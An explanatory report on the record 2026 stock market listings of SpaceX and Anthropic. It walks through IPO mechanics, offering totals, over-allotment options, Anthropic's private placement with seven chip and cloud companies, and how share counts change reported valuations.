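# The stock market listings of Anthropic and SpaceX in 2026

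## What is a stock market listing, and which two companies listed?

A stock market listing admits a company's shares to trading on an exchange, where the public can buy and sell them. In 2026 two companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) listed in the United States within six months of each other, each setting a record for the size of a first share sale. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, which had merged with the AI developer xAI, raised $75 billion in June. That was more than double the $29.4 billion that the oil company Saudi Aramco raised in its 2019 listing, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX IPO Raises $75 Billion in Biggest Debut of All Time* (2026). Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, raised $107.3 billion in November, including the proceeds of a private sale made alongside the public one, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic raises $107.3bn in the biggest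 IPO ever* (2026).

### From confidential draft to closing

An initial public offering (IPO) is the first sale of a company's shares to the general public, after which they trade on a stock exchange. US law requires a company to register any sale of its shares with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, unless the sale qualifies for an exemption. Private companies use these exemptions to raise money from venture capital firms, other companies and wealthy individuals. A company registers its IPO, and much of the work in the months beforehand goes into the registration document.

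The company can begin by sending the SEC a confidential draft, as Anthropic did on 1 June 2026. Anthropic (2026) gave no price or number of shares, but said the draft gave it "the option to go public after the SEC completes its review". SEC staff check the draft for missing or unclear information and for conflicts with accounting rules, and the company revises it in response. The SEC's *Updated Investor Bulletin*, a guide for the public, explains that staff do not judge whether the shares are worth buying.

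Next the company publishes the document. Its main part is the prospectus, which sets out the company's accounts, risks and share terms. US companies usually file it on the SEC's Form S-1. This gives most outsiders their first full look at the business, since a private company doesn't have to publish quarterly results. A large company must include three years of audited accounts and explain how it plans to use the money it raises. It can add the share count and price later. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, left both blank, and Anthropic filled them in through later amendments.

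Next, executives and the underwriters, the investment banks that manage and sell the IPO, present the company to fund managers in a series of meetings called a roadshow. Anthropic also put much of its pitch on a roadshow website, with a letter from the founders, a video and a page of quarterly figures. At this stage a company usually names a price range. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives a range of $70 to $78 a share, whereas SpaceX named a single expected price of $135. The banks ask their clients how many shares they would like and at what price, and record the answers in an order book. These answers are indications of interest, since nobody may accept an offer to buy until the registration takes effect, as Anthropic (2026) noted when it filed its prospectus. A very large order book is therefore better evidence of what investors said they wanted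 than of what they would have paid for.

Once the SEC staff have no more comments, they declare the registration effective, and the company and its banks set the offer price, the fixed price investors pay for shares in the IPO before trading begins. A higher price brings in more money for the company and also for the banks, which usually earn a percentage. But the banks also have to sell every share, to clients whose business they want to keep, and a lower price makes that easier. The SEC staff call the offer price a "negotiated estimate" of the company's value and warn that it may bear little relation to the later trading price.

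Trading normally starts the next day. Big institutions and the banks' rich clients usually receive most of the shares at the offer price, and most individuals can buy only when those first buyers resell on the exchange. The company gets no money from these trades. Most of its existing owners cannot sell yet, because a lock-up bars insiders and earlier investors from selling their shares for a period after the IPO, typically 180 days. With so few shares available, strong demand can push the price up steeply, and the banks may also buy shares in the first days to stop it from falling far. Both effects can fade, and the price may drop when a lock-up ends and many more shares reach the market. A first-day jump shows that buyers wanted more shares than the small number on offer, but it is a poor guide to what they would pay for the whole company.

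The last step is closing, when the banks deliver the shares and investors pay for them. The legal guide *What's the Deal?* (freewritings.law, 2022) puts pricing and closing within about two weeks of the roadshow's start, and SpaceX kept to that timetable. It launched its roadshow on 4 June (SpaceX, 2026), set its price on 11 June (SpaceX, 2026), began trading the next day and closed the offering on 15 June. Anthropic priced its shares on 18 November, began trading on the 19th and closed its offering on the 20th.

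### The terms in round numbers

Larkfield, a fictional company, has 850 million shares, all held by its founders, staff and early investors. It decides to list at an offer price of $10.

Larkfield creates 90 million new shares and sells them in the IPO. Some early investors also sell 10 million of their own shares in the IPO and keep the proceeds. Existing owners who do this are called selling stockholders. The public offering totals 100 million shares and $1 billion, of which Larkfield receives $900 million.

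Larkfield also grants its banks an over-allotment option, or "greenshoe", which is the right to buy extra shares at the offer price for 30 days, usually up to 15% more. The option is standard in most US listings, according to Reuters' *SpaceX IPO haul rises to $85.7 billion after underwriters exercise greenshoe* (2026). It lets the banks sell more shares than the company first planned, which Capital FM's *SpaceX IPO raised $10bn more than thought* says is meant to prevent wild price swings. Larkfield's banks sell investors 115 million shares but have only 100 million, so they must find another 15 million. If the market price rises above the $10 offer price, it is cheapest for the banks to use the option and buy the shares from Larkfield. If the price falls below $10, they buy the 15 million on the exchange, which props up the price, and Larkfield issues no more shares. When banks use the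 whole option, it therefore usually means the shares have held above the offer price.

Finally, Larkfield sells 45 million new shares at $10 to a few of its suppliers. This is a private placement, a sale of shares to chosen investors outside the public offering. If the banks use their option in full, the whole transaction looks like this:

| Part of the sale | Shares | Money raised | Who receives it |
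|---|---|---|---|
| New shares in the IPO | 90 million | $900 million | Larkfield |
| Existing shares in the IPO | 10 million | $100 million | Selling stockholders |
| Over-allotment option | 15 million | $150 million | Larkfield |
| Private placement | 45 million | $450 million | Larkfield |
| Total | 160 million | $1.6 billion | Larkfield $1.5 billion, selling stockholders $100 million |

All these sums are gross proceeds, the money raised before bank fees and other costs. A newspaper could accurately report that the sale raised $1 billion (the public offering on pricing day), $1.45 billion (with the private placement) or $1.6 billion (with the option too), while the company itself took in $1.5 billion. Anthropic's figures differ for the same reasons. On pricing day, Anthropic (2026) announced a public offering of 980 million shares at $83, or about $81.3 billion. The private placement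 brought the total to $107.3 billion, and the option raised it to $119.5 billion, as Anthropic (2026) reported at closing. SpaceX's banks also used their option, and *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Closing of Initial Public Offering* (2026) gives the company's final proceeds as about $85.7 billion. Anthropic's public offering was larger than SpaceX's both on pricing day and at closing, even without the private placement.

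A company's value is different from the money it raises. Larkfield now has 1 billion shares: the original 850 million plus 150 million new ones. (The 10 million sold by early investors already existed.) Its market capitalisation, the share price multiplied by the number of existing shares, is $10 billion at the offer price. But Larkfield has also promised shares to its staff and issued securities convertible into shares, which together could create another 250 million shares. Its fully diluted value, which also counts shares that options, staff awards and convertible securities could create, is $12.5 billion. Both numbers are in common use, and comparing one company's market capitalisation with another's fully diluted value can be misleading.

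If the price rises to $12 on the first day, Larkfield's market capitalisation increases by $2 billion to $12 billion, but the company has no more money to spend. Because of the lock-up, only the 115 million shares that the banks sold are likely to trade that day. The $12 billion is therefore the value of all Larkfield's shares at a price set by trading in about an eighth of them.

### Anthropic and SpaceX before their listings

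Former leaders of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, founded Anthropic in 2021. Anthropic sells access to its AI model, Claude, which people and organisations use for coding and other work. In May 2026 it raised $65 billion from private investors at a valuation of $965 billion, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic vaults to a $965 billion valuation with new funding*. That valuation includes the new money, so the investors valued the company at $900 billion before their investment.

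Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must by law balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, generally elects a majority of the board.

SpaceX is older than Anthropic, and AI is only part of its business. Musk founded it in 2002 to build rockets, and since 2023 it has launched more than 80% of the mass that the world sends into orbit each year, according to its own *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). It also runs Starlink, a network of about 9,600 satellites that had about 10.3 million internet subscribers at the end of March 2026. The AI business came from xAI, which started in 2023 and develops the Grok models. xAI acquired the owner of the social network X in March 2025, and SpaceX acquired xAI, including X, on 2 February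 2026.

Anyone who bought SpaceX shares in June was buying part of a company that runs rocket, satellite internet and social network businesses as well as developing AI. The AI segment, which includes X, brought in about a sixth of the company's revenue in 2025. SpaceX's share sale is therefore a less direct sign of investors' interest in AI than Anthropic's.

The Philadelphia Inquirer puts SpaceX's value at $800 billion in 2025 and $1.25 trillion after the merger. The second figure calls for some caution because SpaceX accounts for the merger as a deal between entities under common control, so it rests less on bargaining between independent parties than Anthropic's $965 billion valuation does. Both companies were still approaching the market at an unprecedented scale. Axios noted in *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*, the day after Anthropic submitted its draft, that no company had ever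 gone public on a US exchange at a valuation above $1 trillion.

### Why they turned to public markets

OpenAI reported raising $122 billion privately in March 2026, more than either SpaceX or Anthropic raised from its share sale, so a shortage of private money does not obviously explain the decision to list.

The usual explanation for the listings is the cost of AI. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder, said on 4 June, three days after the company submitted its draft IPO filing, that the cost of training models was driving companies like Anthropic to go public, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic President Says Training Costs Drive AI Companies Toward Public Market* (2026). Primack's *Anthropic files for its IPO* (2026) gave much the same reason: AI companies need more investment because even their massive revenue is not keeping pace with their spending. SpaceX's accounts support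 this explanation. In 2025 it spent about $20.7 billion on buildings, equipment and other long-lived assets, more than its revenue of $18.7 billion, and $12.7 billion of that spending went to AI.

Anthropic's case is less simple because it had plenty of cash and needed money mainly for future years. Mowshowitz's review of the prospectus, *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), found that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand. It also put Anthropic's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion, about six times the cash it held. These are contracts to buy or rent computing capacity and infrastructure in future years, most of it not yet paid for. Revenue may cover much of that. If it does not, a listed company can sell more shares at a price the market has already set, without negotiating each round with a small group of backers.

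Owners may also want a listing so that they can sell their shares. SEC staff say that early investors often see an IPO as their exit. SpaceX offered only new shares in its IPO, however, and existing owners supplied only about 2% of the shares in Anthropic's. Staff and early backers will have a larger opportunity when the lock-ups end and they can sell on the exchange.

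## How did SpaceX raise $75 billion in June 2026?

SpaceX submitted its first confidential draft on 30 March 2026, eight weeks after acquiring xAI, and completed the sale eleven weeks later. It left the price, the banks' fee and the stock exchange blank in that draft. By the second draft, on 7 May, it had chosen Nasdaq. Between the two drafts, it split each share into five, so the later offer price of $135 is equivalent to $675 for a share before the split.

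SpaceX then filed publicly on 20 May, according to orthogonal.info's *The SpaceX 424B Prospectus Is Free on SEC EDGAR* (2026), a blog post that copies the main terms from the cover of the final prospectus.

### One price instead of a range

At the start of June, SpaceX still seemed to be planning a price range. Its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 1 June, has two blanks for the bottom and top of the range. Two days later, the company replaced them with a single expected price of $135.

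SpaceX offered 555,555,555 Class A shares at $135 each, for a total of $74,999,999,925, which is $75 short of $75 billion. It apparently chose the $75 billion target and the price first, then divided and rounded down to get the number of shares.

A price range lets a company and its banks adjust the price as orders come in, and a final price near or above the top of the range suggests that investors wanted more shares than were on offer. SpaceX instead named a single price, $135 a share, before the roadshow began. It left itself some room to raise that price, since its European *Prospectus for the public offering to retail investors* (2026) set a maximum of $162, 20% above the expected price. But SpaceX confirmed $135 on 11 June, so the strength of demand is hard to judge from the offer price.

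SpaceX opened a website for the IPO when the roadshow started on 4 June. SpaceX's *Free Writing Prospectus* (2026), a filing that covers marketing material outside the main prospectus, lists a factsheet, case studies, a video and the roadshow presentation among its contents. The company also sought small investors in several countries. Davis Polk's *SpaceX $75 billion IPO*, a note from one of the law firms on the deal, calls the offering the first US IPO with simultaneous public offerings in Australia, Canada, the European Union, Japan and the United Kingdom. The European prospectus covered up to 55,555,555 shares, a tenth of the total.

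The SEC declared the registration effective on 11 June, and trading began on Nasdaq and its Texas exchange the next day. The shares opened at $150, and The Standard's *SpaceX IPO raises US$85.7 billion as underwriters exercise greenshoe option* reports a first-day gain of 19%. The shares closed at $125 on 4 August, below the offer price, according to Michigan Public's *SpaceX's revenue rises as its once-soaring stock price drifts back to Earth* (2026).

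### The seller, the banks and the fee

SpaceX sold only new shares, so all the money, minus fees and costs, went to the company. Early backers held preferred shares, which carry special rights that private investors often ask for. These converted into ordinary Class A or Class B shares when the IPO closed, as SpaceX's *Form 8-K* (2026) records, but the conversion raised no money.

SpaceX offered 555.6 million shares, roughly 4% of the approximately 13.1 billion it expected to have after the sale. Class A shares carry one vote each and Class B shares carry ten, which left Musk with about 82% of the votes.

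At SpaceX's request, the banks set aside up to 5% of the offering, worth $3.75 billion at the offer price, for employees and other people its executives chose. The lock-up did not cover these shares, so buyers could sell them at once.

Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley, BofA Securities, Citigroup and J.P. Morgan represented a group of more than 20 banks. Some already had other business with SpaceX. Goldman's banking arm was one of the lenders on a short-term bridge loan that SpaceX took out in March, and Bank of America administered its main credit facility. The banks agreed to buy all 555,555,555 shares if they bought any, subject to the usual closing conditions. Once they had signed, the banks bore the risk that some investors might not pay.

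For this they earned $0.90 a share, or $500 million, according to the blog orthogonal.info. That is two-thirds of 1% of the money raised. A blog is a weak source for such a large fee, but the figure fits SpaceX's own estimates. In its filing of 3 June, SpaceX put its other costs at about $55 million and expected to keep about $74.4 billion, which is what remains of $75 billion after those costs and a $500 million fee.

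### The final total was $86.25 billion

SpaceX gave its banks an option to buy another 83,333,333 shares, the usual 15% of the offering. The banks had bought all of them by 15 June, the second day of trading. The timing fits the first day's price rise, since at that day's closing price the shares would have cost about $2.1 billion more on the exchange than from SpaceX.

Once the banks had taken the extra shares from SpaceX, they no longer needed to buy any on the exchange, so the share price lost one source of support in the following weeks.

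| Part of the sale | Shares | Gross proceeds | Banks' fee | Left for SpaceX after all costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original offering | 555,555,555 | $75.00 billion | $0.5 billion | $74.4 billion |
| Over-allotment option | 83,333,333 | $11.25 billion | None | $11.25 billion |
| Total | 638,888,888 | $86.25 billion | $0.5 billion | $85.7 billion |

Most news reports give the final total as $85.7 billion instead. That figure comes from SpaceX's closing announcement, which called it gross proceeds, apparently by mistake. The same announcement lists 638,888,888 shares, which cost investors $86.25 billion at $135 each. Before the sale, SpaceX had also estimated that it would keep $85.7 billion after fees and costs if the banks used the whole option. In its second-quarter results, SpaceX (2026) called the same $85.7 billion "net proceeds", which fits the arithmetic.

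Reuters reported that the option had raised the total from $75 billion to $85.7 billion, but the first figure is before costs and the second is after them. The two figures imply that the option added $10.7 billion, when it added $11.25 billion and brought the total before costs to $86.25 billion. That total is comparable with Anthropic's published totals, which are also before costs.

### How far it passed Saudi Aramco

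Sources also report two totals for Saudi Aramco's 2019 IPO, the previous record. GovCon Wire, a trade news site, gives $25.6 billion, while Bloomberg gives $29.4 billion. Bloomberg's figure is 15% larger, which is what a fully used over-allotment option would add.

On that reading, SpaceX raised 2.9 times as much as Aramco, whether both companies' over-allotment options are excluded ($75 billion against $25.6 billion) or included ($86.25 billion against $29.4 billion). The usual comparison, $75 billion against $29.4 billion, gives a ratio of about 2.6 because it includes Aramco's option but not SpaceX's. These figures are not adjusted for inflation since 2019, but inflation could not explain a gap this wide.

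### Was it an AI listing?

Journalists often treated SpaceX as an AI company. WNYC's *SpaceX blasts off with a record-breaking $75 billion IPO* grouped it with two other huge AI-related IPOs because it had acquired xAI. Fortune (2026) called it a "satellite-internet and AI conglomerate", which is a more accurate description of what buyers were getting.

SpaceX reports its results in three segments: Space (rockets and spacecraft), Connectivity (mainly Starlink) and AI (Grok, the social network X and the company's data centres). In its 3 June filing, SpaceX estimated each segment's total addressable market, meaning the sales it could make if it won every possible customer.

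| Segment | Revenue in 2025 | Capital spending in 2025 | Estimated addressable market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space | $4.1 billion | $3.8 billion | $0.4 trillion |
| Connectivity | $11.4 billion | $4.2 billion | $1.6 trillion |
| AI | $3.2 billion | $12.7 billion | $26.5 trillion |

SpaceX earned most of its revenue from satellite internet, but most of its capital spending went to AI. AI's share of that spending was rising and reached 76% in the first three months of 2026. AI also made up 93% of the market that SpaceX told investors it could pursue. That 93% is the least reliable of these figures because most of it comes from a $22.7 trillion estimate for business applications, and SpaceX warned that its market estimates might prove inaccurate.

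SpaceX presented its three businesses to investors as one plan, in which rockets and Starlink would partly serve to build an AI business. It argued that the winners in AI will be the companies that can add computing power fastest and most cheaply, and that a shortage of electricity limits how much anyone can add on Earth. It said solar panels can produce more than five times as much energy per square metre in orbit as on the ground. SpaceX already builds rockets and satellites, and Starlink could carry data between orbiting computers and their users. The company therefore proposed to put AI data centres in space, starting as early as 2028.

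The plan depends on far more launches. SpaceX's goal is to add 100 gigawatts of computing capacity in orbit each year, about 100 times what its two main data centre sites in and around Memphis provided. It estimated that this would require lifting about a million tonnes a year, roughly 450 times the 2,213 tonnes it lifted in 2025. Starship, the rocket meant to carry this cargo, had made 12 test flights by the time of the IPO but had not begun delivering payloads to orbit. The company acknowledged that orbital computing and several of its other projects "may not achieve commercial viability".

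SpaceX's AI business on the ground was more concrete. SpaceX described Grok as one of the world's most advanced models and was training the next version, Grok 5. About 550 million people a month used X or Grok, but only about 117 million of them used Grok's AI features. SpaceX also had an option to buy Cursor, which makes AI tools for programmers, for $60 billion in SpaceX shares. At the offer price, SpaceX would have to issue about 444 million new shares, four-fifths as many as it first offered in the IPO.

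The most valuable AI customer in SpaceX's filing was Anthropic, a competitor. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent computing capacity from SpaceX, including about 325,000 Nvidia chips, for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with lower payments in the first two months. The full rate comes to $15 billion a year, nearly five times the revenue of SpaceX's AI segment in 2025. After the first three months, either side could end the contract with 90 days' notice. People who bought SpaceX shares in June were betting partly on Anthropic's need for computing power, five months before they could buy shares in Anthropic.

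This was arguably not an AI listing, because little of SpaceX's revenue came from AI when it sold the shares. Even the AI segment's revenue overstates the amount, because it includes advertising on X. Advertising supplied $343 million of the segment's $818 million in the first quarter, according to a breakdown SpaceX published in August. The remaining $475 million, which includes some X subscriptions, was about a tenth of the company's revenue. Starlink was also the only one of the three businesses making an operating profit. An investor could reasonably have bought the shares for Starlink and regarded the AI spending as a cost.

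SpaceX's mix of revenue changed quickly after the sale. AI brought in about a third of revenue in the second quarter, largely because new contracts to rent out computing capacity added $1.6 billion. Investors knew about the Anthropic contract when they bought shares in June, so some were probably paying for that growth.

The label "AI listing" therefore fits SpaceX's spending and promised growth, but it poorly describes the business the company had built by June.

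## How did Anthropic raise $107 billion, and why is the final figure $119.5 billion?

Anthropic's sale had more parts than SpaceX's. Anthropic and its co-founders sold shares to the public, and seven technology companies privately bought another $26 billion of shares at the same price.

### The offering grew by a third in eight days

Anthropic submitted its confidential draft on 1 June and published its prospectus 21 weeks later, on 26 October. SpaceX took about seven weeks between the same two steps. On 2 November Anthropic added its results for the third quarter, which ended in September. It started its roadshow on 10 November, 15 days after publishing the prospectus. SpaceX also waited 15 days, the minimum that the SEC requires of a company that starts with a confidential draft.

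When the roadshow began, Anthropic (2026) planned a public offering of 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, which would have raised between $57.8 billion and $64.4 billion. The banks had an option to buy another 123.75 million shares. Even if they had bought them all at the top price, the offering would have raised $74.0 billion, which would not have been a record because SpaceX raised $75 billion before its own option.

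Anthropic repeated those terms in the amended prospectus it filed on 17 November. The next day it increased the offering by 19%, to 980 million shares, and set the offer price at $83, $5 above the top of the range. It registered the extra shares in a short supplementary filing that took effect immediately.

The public offering now came to $81.3 billion, a third more than the $61.1 billion it would have raised at the middle of the original range. The extra shares added about $11.5 billion and the higher price added $8.8 billion. Without the extra shares, Anthropic would have missed the record even at $83 a share, because 825 million shares would have raised only $68.5 billion.

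Selling more shares usually makes a high price harder to get, so raising both the price and the number of shares is a fairly good sign of demand. SpaceX set a single fixed price, so its pricing gave no such evidence. Investors had asked for several times as many shares as Anthropic was offering, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic clinches biggest IPO ever with $105b offering* (2026), a Reuters report. Anthropic's price range was not obviously cautious, which matters because a company chooses its own range and a cautious one is easier to beat. Stanciuc puts the $83 offer price about 41% above what private investors paid in May, so even $70 was nearly a fifth above the May price.

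The banks had bought all 147 million shares in their enlarged option by the closing on 20 November, the day after trading began on Nasdaq. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), the price fell back close to $83 that day before ending at $88.91.

### What the two totals include

Bloomberg's $107.3 billion figure combines the public offering and the private placement, as Stanciuc explains. The over-allotment option accounts for the rest of the $119.5 billion that Anthropic announced at closing.

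| Part of the sale | Shares | Gross proceeds | Anthropic's part, before fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| New shares in the IPO | 956,351,354 | $79.38 billion | $79.38 billion |
| Co-founders' shares in the IPO | 23,648,646 | $1.96 billion | None |
| **Public offering at pricing** | 980,000,000 | $81.34 billion | $79.38 billion |
| Private placement | 313,253,007 | $26.00 billion | $26.00 billion |
| **Total at pricing** | 1,293,253,007 | $107.34 billion | $105.38 billion |
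| Over-allotment option | 147,000,000 | $12.20 billion | $12.20 billion |
| **Total at closing** | 1,440,253,007 | $119.54 billion | $117.58 billion |

The extra $12.2 billion came from the option shares, which banks normally sell along with the rest, so it does not mean that a new group of buyers appeared between Wednesday and Friday. The public offering grew to 1.127 billion shares and $93.5 billion, while the placement stayed at $26.0 billion.

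Some reports gave other numbers, such as the "$105b" in AsiaOne's headline, which is in Singapore dollars and refers to the public offering of about US$81.3 billion. The headline number is close, by coincidence, to the US$105.4 billion that Anthropic was due to receive at pricing from the public offering and the placement together.

Anthropic kept $117.6 billion before fees, with $91.6 billion coming from the public offering and $26.0 billion from the placement. This amount differs from all of the headline totals and excludes the roughly $2.0 billion that the co-founders received for their shares.

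Anthropic paid the banks a fee of $0.56122 for each share in the public offering, according to *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a newsletter analysis of the final prospectus. That is 0.68% of the offer price, almost the same as SpaceX's 0.67%. The fee on the 980 million shares sold at pricing comes to almost exactly $550 million, so Anthropic and the banks probably agreed on a round sum and divided it by the number of shares.

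Unlike SpaceX, Anthropic agreed to pay its banks their usual fee on the option shares too, according to its preliminary prospectus. On that basis, fees on all the shares Anthropic itself sold to the public came to about $620 million, and the company kept roughly $117 billion, which matches the estimate Zinner takes from the final prospectus.

### The co-founders' sale

The selling stockholders were Anthropic's seven co-founders, according to NPR's *AI giant Anthropic raises more than $100 billion in record-setting IPO* (2026). They offered 23,648,646 shares when the roadshow began. When the offering grew by 155 million shares, all of the extra shares came from Anthropic.

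Each of the seven co-founders seems to have planned to sell $250 million of shares. The number of shares in their sale divides exactly by seven, into 3,378,378 each, which would have been worth about $250 million at $74, the middle of the original price range. At the final price of $83, an equal split would have given each of them about $280 million before fees.

The co-founders' shares made up only 2.1% of the final public offering, so including them barely changes the comparison with SpaceX, which sold only new shares. They matter more to the claim that "Anthropic raised" the full amount, because $2.0 billion of it went to the seven co-founders.

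### Who bought shares in the private placement?

Seven technology companies bought shares in the placement. TSMC Partners, the smallest buyer, belongs to the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC.

| Buyer | Amount paid | Class N shares |
|---|---|---|
| Google | $10.0 billion | 120,481,927 |
| NVIDIA | $10.0 billion | 120,481,927 |
| AMD | $2.5 billion | 30,120,481 |
| Broadcom | $1.0 billion | 12,048,192 |
| Micron | $1.0 billion | 12,048,192 |
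| Microsoft | $1.0 billion | 12,048,192 |
| TSMC Partners | $0.5 billion | 6,024,096 |
| Total | $26.0 billion | 313,253,007 |

Five of the seven sell Anthropic chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners. The other two, Micron and TSMC, supply the wider chip industry. Amazon, which owned more of Anthropic after the IPO than any of the seven, did not take part. Some of the convertible notes it already held turned into about 293 million shares at the IPO, but this brought Anthropic no new cash.

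The seven companies had agreed to the purchases by the time the roadshow began. Each committed a fixed sum and accepted whatever offer price the IPO produced. At $74 a share they would have received 351.4 million shares, and at $83 they received 38 million fewer, but the placement would have raised $26.0 billion at either price. Its size therefore shows how much these companies were willing to invest in Anthropic, but is little evidence of whether they thought $83 was a good price.

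EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Names Seven Buyers for Conditional $26 Billion Placement* (2026) reported during the roadshow that the placement could go ahead only if the IPO closed. The IPO did not depend on the placement. If the placement had failed, public investors would still have received their shares, but the company would have had $26 billion less cash than they had expected.

Anthropic did not register the placement shares with the SEC and paid the banks no fee on them. The fee would have been about $176 million at the rate it paid on the public shares. The buyers did not have to sign a lock-up, but US securities law limits how soon they can resell unregistered shares to the public.

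The public bought Class A shares, which carry one vote each. The seven companies received Class N shares, which have the same claim on Anthropic's profits but no vote, except where the law requires one. A Class N share generally becomes a voting Class A share when its holder sells it to an unrelated buyer. If Google sold its shares to a pension fund, for example, the fund could vote with them.

The suppliers paid the same $83 a share as the public, even though their shares carry no vote. They may not have given up much, since a special share already gives the co-founders 50.1% of the votes on general matters. Anthropic also raised $26 billion from its business partners this way without giving them votes on how to run the company.

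Part of the $26 billion came from financing that Anthropic had already arranged. Google had agreed to provide up to another $20 billion if Anthropic met certain conditions, and its $10 billion purchase used up half of that. AMD had agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic shares as its chips reached set delivery and deployment milestones, and its $2.5 billion purchase counts towards that commitment.

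Zinner points out that these two purchases turned $12.5 billion of promised financing into cash and reduced what Anthropic could draw later by the same amount. The cash was still worth more to Anthropic than the promises, because Anthropic no longer had to wait for the money or meet the conditions. Anyone adding the placement to Anthropic's other sources of finance should count that $12.5 billion only once. Excluding it, the whole transaction brought Anthropic about $105 billion before fees.

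NVIDIA's $10 billion may be a similar case. Cape Fear Advisors links it to an agreement NVIDIA disclosed in 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, though the newsletter says this link is its own inference. If the inference is right, the buyers had already offered all but $3.5 billion of the placement in some form.

### Comparing Anthropic with SpaceX

SpaceX's totals include no private placement, so a fair comparison has to leave out the last two rows of this table, which add $26.0 billion only to Anthropic's total.

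| What the figure includes | SpaceX | Anthropic | Anthropic's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public offering at pricing | $75.0 billion | $81.3 billion | 8% |
| Public offering with the option | $86.25 billion | $93.5 billion | 8% |
| Only the company's own shares, with the option | $86.25 billion | $91.6 billion | 6% |
| At pricing, with Anthropic's placement | $75.0 billion | $107.3 billion | 43% |
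| At closing, with the option and Anthropic's placement | $86.25 billion | $119.5 billion | 39% |

Anthropic holds the record for money raised in an IPO, with or without the option, and even without the co-founders' shares. Its lead over SpaceX is much smaller than it looks in the headlines, though. NPR compared Anthropic's total of more than $107 billion with SpaceX's $75 billion, a gap of about $32 billion, but $26 billion of that gap comes from the private placement. In the public offerings alone, Anthropic raised $6.3 billion more than SpaceX at pricing and $7.3 billion more after both options.

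One can reasonably count the placement, because the seven companies paid the offer price at almost the same time as the public, and Anthropic can spend their money in the same way. The $119.5 billion figure is the better starting point for working out how much cash the whole transaction produced, but it is a poor measure of how much the public bought, because Anthropic chose the placement buyers itself and had already arranged part of the money.

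A comparison of the two IPOs should leave out money raised outside the public offerings. If it included Anthropic's placement, it would be unclear whether to include SpaceX's bonds too. SpaceX completed a $25 billion bond sale on 26 June, 11 days after its IPO closed (SiliconANGLE, 2026), and adding that to its IPO would give a total of about $111 billion. However, bonds are loans that SpaceX must repay, so they are not equivalent to Anthropic's placement.

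Anthropic's $119.5 billion also can't be compared directly with the commonly reported $85.7 billion for SpaceX, because SpaceX's figure is what remained after costs. By that measure, Anthropic kept about $91 billion from its public offering, 6% more than SpaceX.

Anthropic's IPO raised more money than SpaceX's, but SpaceX still holds the record for a company's value at listing. In June the law firm Davis Polk had described SpaceX's IPO as the largest by both measures. At their offer prices, SpaceX's existing shares were worth about $1.8 trillion and Anthropic's about $1.1 trillion. Anthropic raised more because it sold a larger part of the company. Its public offering at pricing covered about 7.4% of its shares, compared with roughly 4% for SpaceX.

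## Is each company worth about a trillion dollars?

At the offer prices, both companies were worth more than a trillion dollars. "About a trillion" was roughly right for Anthropic if only its existing shares are counted, but far too low for SpaceX. Anthropic's existing shares were worth about $1.1 trillion at $83 each, or about $1.5 trillion together with the shares it has promised to staff, Amazon and others. SpaceX's existing shares were worth about $1.8 trillion at $135 each.

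Reports of Anthropic's value differ mainly because they use different share counts. They all use the same offer price, but the published counts range from 7.6 billion to 18.1 billion shares.

### How many shares does Anthropic have?

On 10 November, before setting its price, Anthropic announced a range of $70 to $78 a share. By midday, valuations in headlines ranged from $968 billion to $1.405 trillion, according to *How to Read an AI Headline* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). The lowest figure matches the middle of the price range multiplied by the number of existing shares, and the highest matches the top of the range multiplied by the fully diluted share count.

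The final prospectus gave firmer numbers, which Cape Fear Advisors added up the morning after pricing:

| Count | Shares | Value at $83 | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting count | 12.37 billion | $1.03 trillion | Existing shares, except those that Anthropic's own subsidiary holds |
| Existing shares at pricing | 13.22 billion | $1.10 trillion | All shares after the public offering and the private placement |
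| Existing shares at closing | 13.37 billion | $1.11 trillion | The same, plus the banks' over-allotment option |
| Fully diluted | 18.14 billion | $1.51 trillion | Existing shares at pricing, plus those that awards, notes and other promises could create |

The accounting count is lower because it excludes 847 million shares, worth about $70 billion at the offer price, that Anthropic put into its Public Benefit Fund. The shares legally exist, but a wholly owned subsidiary of Anthropic holds them, and a company's claim on itself adds nothing to what its other owners have. The accounting count gives a value closest to $1 trillion. If the fund gives the shares to someone outside the company, every count will include them.

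The fully diluted count adds 4.9 billion shares, almost a third of which would go to Amazon. Amazon holds notes, a form of loan, with a face value of $6.2 billion. They convert into a fixed 1.84 billion shares at about $3.37 each. About 293 million of those shares were issued at the IPO, and the other 1.55 billion were worth $128 billion at the offer price. A cap on Amazon's ownership prevents it from converting all the notes at once, so more will convert at the end of each quarter as the cap allows. Anthropic must repay in cash any notes that remain at maturity.

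The rest of the gap comes from staff options, stock units that staff have not yet earned, shares that Anthropic owes under a donation-matching scheme and shares it held back from acquisitions. The prospectus counts options using the treasury method, which assumes that the company uses the money it receives from option holders to buy back shares at the market price, and counts only the net increase in shares. The fully diluted count therefore rises slightly when the share price does.

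Amazon would want to convert its $3.37 notes at almost any plausible share price, so leaving them out of the share count understates how many shares will eventually have a claim on Anthropic's profits. The case for including all the staff awards is weaker, because staff still have to earn some of them through future work. Adding only the shares from Amazon's remaining notes to the existing shares gives 14.9 billion shares and a value of about $1.24 trillion at the offer price.

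Shortly after trading began on 19 November, Google Finance's *Anthropic PBC (ANT) Stock Price & News* showed a price of $96, a market value of $1.27 trillion and 7.58 billion shares. But 7.58 billion shares at $96 each are worth only $728 billion. A market value of $1.27 trillion implies about 13.2 billion shares, in line with the existing count in the prospectus.

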